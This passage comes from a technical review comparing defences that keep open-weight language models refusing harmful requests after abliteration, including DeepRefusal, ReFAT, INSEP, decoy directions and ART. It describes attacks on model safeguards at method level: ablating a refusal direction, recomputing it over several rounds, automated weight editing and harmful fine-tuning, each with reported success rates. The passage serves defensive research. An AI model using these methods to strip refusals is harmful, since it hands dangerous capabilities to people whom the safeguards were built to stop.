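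Ablation succeeds 3.3% of the time in the row for p = 0.5 but 0.2% of the time in the main results, although both use the same method on the same model. The results for CodeAttack, prefilling and over-refusal also differ, but by less. Perhaps Xie and colleagues trained the model twice. If so, this is the paper's only evidence of how much training runs differ, and the difference is small compared with the fall from 92.5%. It would matter more when choosing p, because the protection appears suddenly just below 0.5.

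### The cost in ability

The models lost little general knowledge in the training. On the MMLU exam, Llama 3's score fell from 63.8 to 63.6, and no model lost more than a point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 fell from 75.4 to 72.4, Llama 2 and Mistral lost about a point each, and Gemma gained more than four.

Conversational performance fell more, as measured by MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to open-ended questions out of 10. Llama 3 fell from 6.89 to 5.94, Mistral from 6.55 to 5.65, Gemma from 5.40 to 4.63 and Llama 2 from 5.09 to 4.71. The average loss of 0.75 points is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "minimal performance degradation".

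The loss probably comes from the training data or settings, which a developer could improve, rather than from ablation. Refusal training on the same data, without ablation, lowers scores by 0.76 points on average. It lowers them less than DeepRefusal does on the two Llama models and more on Mistral and Gemma. In tests by Yu and colleagues, who drew on similar data, scores fell by 0.14 to 0.39 points with refusal training and by 0.07 to 0.26 with ReFAT. In Xie and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers lowered scores by only 0.08 points on average.

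Xie and colleagues nevertheless argue that circuit breakers badly damage Llama 3, reporting a drop in its GSM8K score from 75.44 to 42.84, but the second score is almost certainly a mistake. Their scores for Llama 3 with circuit breakers, 58.82 on MMLU and 42.84 on GSM8K, match their scores for Mistral with circuit breakers to two decimal places. Both are plausible for Mistral, which scores 59.00 and 41.70 without circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues measured 65.0 and 78.5 for their own Llama 3 version, close to the original model's 65.6 and 78.6. The error remains in the published conference version.

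### The cost in refused harmless requests

Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal on 100 harmless questions from XSTest and 100 from *OR-Bench* (2024). The table shows the percentage of questions each defended model refused.

| Model | Refusal training | Refusal training with harmful prefixes | Circuit breakers | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.0 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 21.5 |
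| Mistral 7B | 33.0 | 36.0 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 20.0 | 28.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |

With 200 questions, a rate near 30% is uncertain by about six points either way, so some of these differences mean little. The larger differences vary by model. DeepRefusal has the lowest over-refusal rate on Mistral and the highest on Gemma. Adding ablation to training with harmful prefixes raises over-refusal by 9 points on Llama 3, but halves it on Llama 2 and cuts it by three quarters on Mistral. The steady rise with p in the earlier table may therefore be specific to Llama 3. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports similar variation for other defences, such as added safety prompts and input filters, and concludes that over-refusal depends on the combination of defence and model.

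Models trained with circuit breakers refuse less often than those trained with DeepRefusal, except for Mistral. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the circuit-breaker method, which partly replaces refusing with suppressing harmful content.

Xie and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates for the original models, so readers can't tell how much DeepRefusal raises them. Yu and colleagues measured over-refusal with and without ReFAT on 100 XSTest questions. The original Llama 3 refused 2.8%, Mistral 7.6% and Gemma 10.8%, and ReFAT changed these rates by less than five percentage points. But half of Xie and colleagues' questions come from OR-Bench, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

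Xie and colleagues kept the test questions separate from the borderline examples in the training data, but both come from the same two collections and share a style. A defended model might therefore refuse more often when a borderline question looks less familiar.

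## Whether the protection survives an attacker who holds the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can try many attacks and keep whichever works best, so a defence for open-weight models is only as good as its result against the strongest attack. The most direct criticism of DeepRefusal on this point comes from Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan Chase, who published a rival defence called INSEP in November 2026. They base their criticism on DeepRefusal's design and on tests of similar methods, and did not test DeepRefusal itself.

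### One direction or many

Brugere and colleagues object that DeepRefusal and ReFAT train a model to keep refusing after one estimated direction is removed, but leave its activations on harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart. As long as the two groups of activations differ, an attacker can compute another direction from different prompts, layers or tokens, and that direction may still control refusal.

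Whether the protection survives an attacker who holds the weights depends partly on how many directions control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports several independent ones. According to Brugere and colleagues' summary, that paper treats the directions as distinct mechanisms. If they are distinct, training a model to refuse when one direction is removed does not necessarily protect the others.

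*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a paper from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, reports more mixed results. It computes 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime, declining a task the model can't perform, and asking for missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportion, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Ablating the safety direction made safety refusals fall sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

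Removing one direction may be enough to disable safety refusals in an undefended model, but Brugere and colleagues worry that a model trained to refuse without that direction may have developed others.

Xie and colleagues had already partly tested this on Llama 3 with alternative directions, including Wollschläger and colleagues' method, and these attacks almost always failed. Brugere and colleagues overlook that test when they state, in their survey of earlier evaluations, that no previous defence faced more than one abliteration-type attack. But the objection holds for Llama 2, where a direction recomputed on the defended model partly worked.

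INSEP's own results also show that an attacker can't necessarily use a difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained with INSEP, a simple classifier could still separate the two groups almost perfectly. When Brugere and colleagues removed the direction this classifier relied on, the model's harm score was only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in the undefended model, removing the classifier's direction led to a lower harm score than removing the ordinary refusal direction (0.40 against 0.54), although the classifier's direction separated the two groups slightly better. A direction can reflect what a request is about without controlling whether the model refuses it. Separable activations are therefore a reason to test DeepRefusal further, but not evidence that it fails.

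A more demanding test is to recompute the direction repeatedly. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, simulated an attacker who removes one direction, computes another from what remains, and continues for up to eight rounds. On Llama 3 8B, a single round succeeded less than 5% of the time against either ReFAT or circuit breakers, but repeated rounds raised the highest success rate to 60% against ReFAT and 75% against circuit breakers. The attack also damaged the models. ReFAT's conversation score fell from 7.37 to 4.01 out of 10 by the last round. Muhamed and colleagues did not test DeepRefusal, and Xie and colleagues' published tests don't include repeated recomputation.

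### Edited weights and the public original

Automated abliteration tools search for an edit to the weights that suppresses refusal with little damage to the model. In April 2026, Xie and colleagues reported on their project's code page that their released Llama 3 checkpoint had resisted the most prominent of these tools. They wrote that attackers appeared unable to get past its safeguards "without triggering severe performance collapse", but gave no refusal rates or ability scores. An outside developer later reported editing the checkpoint's weights, without retraining, to produce a copy that answered 89 of 100 harmful prompts.

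Resistance to one attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another, as Muhamed and colleagues found when they ran the same tool on other defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and for the tool each figure is the highest rate among 200 attempts. RepBend is another defence that changes how a model represents harmful requests.

| Defence | Ablation while the model runs | Automated weight editing |
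|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8 | 82.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 |

ReFAT nearly stopped ordinary ablation but gave almost no protection against the tool, whereas RepBend resisted both. A trained defence can therefore withstand this tool, so Xie and colleagues' report is plausible, but it covers only one tool and one checkpoint.

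Results for the same defence also vary between papers. Ablation succeeded against latent adversarial training 91.0% of the time in Xie and colleagues' tests, but only 6.8% of the time here. The version Muhamed and colleagues tested refused nearly 80% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, so part of its apparent strength may come from refusing too much.

Even a perfect defence could not protect Llama 3 now, because the undefended model is public and an attacker can ignore the DeepRefusal version and remove the refusal direction from the original. The same is true of the other three models in Xie and colleagues' paper. To prevent this, a developer would have to apply DeepRefusal before a model's first release and never publish the undefended version.

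Other researchers state this condition openly. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) describes a defence that trains a model to give plausible but wrong answers once someone has removed its refusals, and says that the defence fails if the original model is public. Muhamed and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker doesn't have the original. Developers can realistically meet this condition for new models, since DeepRefusal takes little compute to train and starts from a finished chat model.

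### Harmful fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues exclude harmful fine-tuning in a footnote and describe defences against it as separate work. This exclusion is common in the field. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), which presents another defence against abliteration, also claims no protection against fine-tuning and notes that a few harmful examples can undo safety training.

Tests of other defences suggest a large gap between resisting abliteration and resisting harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned seven defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful data for 100 steps. One of the defences, Booster, was designed specifically to resist this kind of training. The defended versions had harm scores between 0.705 and 0.790, and four scored worse than the undefended model, which scored 0.727. Under the most damaging abliteration attack on each, the same defences scored between 0.004 and 0.701.

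DeepRefusal was not among the seven, and the test used only one small model. But DeepRefusal's training does not simulate an attacker who retrains the weights, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

A defence with this gap could still be useful against people who rely on ready-made abliteration tools. Muhamed and colleagues make this argument for their own method, saying that such tools are the easy option and account for most tampering. The benefit shrinks once a more capable attacker fine-tunes the model and shares the result, because others can then download that copy.

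### What ReFAT's results imply

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. ReFAT is the closest relative of DeepRefusal among them, and it did badly, with an average score of 0.391. The undefended models averaged 0.469 and INSEP 0.799. The score combines safety with the quality of the model's replies:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU after ÷ MMLU before)

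Harm is the average harm score under five attacks, four that edit the weights and one that uses prefilling. Coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, and directness is the share that address the question. The formula uses only the worst of the three quality measures, so a defence can't make up for garbled replies by refusing few harmless requests. The last term lowers the score if the model loses general knowledge.

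On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, ReFAT's average harm was 0.696 and its lowest quality measure was 0.961, with no loss on MMLU, so its score was (1 − 0.696) × 0.961 × 1, or about 0.29. The undefended model scored higher, at 0.47, because its average harm was only 0.504, so by this measure ReFAT made the model easier to attack.

That result is hard to reconcile with the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, in which ReFAT lowered the success rate of ordinary ablation on all six models they tried. The benefit varied greatly. Ablation never succeeded against ReFAT on Yi 1.5 9B, but it succeeded 57.6% of the time on Mistral 7B, down from 86.3%. For Llama 3, Muhamed and colleagues used a released ReFAT checkpoint. Brugere and colleagues had no public code, so they rebuilt the method from its paper, and their version may be weaker than the original. They searched for better settings on Qwen2.5, but the best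 ReFAT version they report scored only 0.398.

Brugere and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since they designed both the winning method, INSEP, and the measure used to compare the methods. Some of their choices favour INSEP. Their tests include a prefilling attack, which INSEP trains against and ReFAT does not, but without that attack INSEP still averaged 0.789 and ReFAT 0.371. The attacks also estimate the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap with INSEP's training data, but when the researchers attacked INSEP on Llama 3.2 1B using a separate set of prompts, its harm score was only 0.033.

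The result for ReFAT does not carry over directly to DeepRefusal, which trains on harmful prefixes and keeps its refusal direction fixed. Training on the prefixes would probably help. When Brugere and colleagues added similar training to ReFAT on Qwen2.5, its harm score under prefilling fell from 0.532 to 0.199, still above the undefended model's 0.101. If nothing else changed, this improvement would raise ReFAT's overall score on that model only from about 0.29 to 0.36.

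The rest of the difference would have to come from better resistance to weight editing. A fixed direction might provide that resistance, but the only evidence is Xie and colleagues' test of a recomputed direction on Llama 3.

### Spoiling the attacker's estimate

INSEP takes a different approach from DeepRefusal. Rather than prepare the model to lose its refusal direction, it tries to stop the attacker from finding that direction. Because the usual estimate is a difference between two averages, Brugere and colleagues train the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the resulting direction. They minimize

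separability = (difference between the two averages)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

where both the averages and the variances are measured along that direction. At each step, the training program picks the prompts that are easiest to tell apart, recomputes the direction and reduces the separability. Other parts of the loss preserve the model's original refusals and helpful answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, training reduced the difference between the averages from 2.13 to 0.09 and widened the typical spread within each group from 0.39 to 1.33. Across the eight models, the average harm score under ordinary abliteration was 0.080 with INSEP and 0.455 without a defence.

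INSEP has a version of the weakness that Brugere and colleagues, who developed it, criticize in DeepRefusal. It normally trains only on activations at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could choose among the last five tokens as well as among layers, the worst harm score on Llama 3.2 1B rose to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered its worst score to 0.133. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction against the defended model.

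Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) leaves the refusal direction in place and adds a stronger decoy signal. Muhamed and colleagues rewrite a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that harmful prompts produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. This signal dominates the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, so ablation mostly removes the decoy. One run takes about two minutes on a single A100 and leaves the model's other weights unchanged. On Llama 3 8B, DDO cut the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Against a variant with more varied decoys, attacks that repeatedly recomputed the direction succeeded up to 65% of the time.

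In *Bait-and-Recover*, the false signal lasts only one layer. A small added component distorts the activations where the attacker is likely to measure them, and another in the next layer repairs them before they affect the answer. The test used an automated abliteration tool on four Qwen and Gemma models and counted only edits that barely changed ordinary behaviour. Under the most effective of these edits, the average refusal rate was 71.75% with the defence and 16.25% without it. The test covered only attackers who estimate the refusal direction by subtracting one average activation from another, so a different method of estimating it might avoid the false signal.

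Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) is closer to DeepRefusal because it also trains the model under a simulated attack. At each training step, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, 2026) abliterate a temporary copy of the model at the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely. They then update the model so that the edited copy is less likely to give them, whereas DeepRefusal makes a refusal more likely.

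On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but had no effect on harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77% of the time either way. Kuo and colleagues then combined ART with TAR, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning. Fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time against the combination, and abliteration succeeded 67% of the time.
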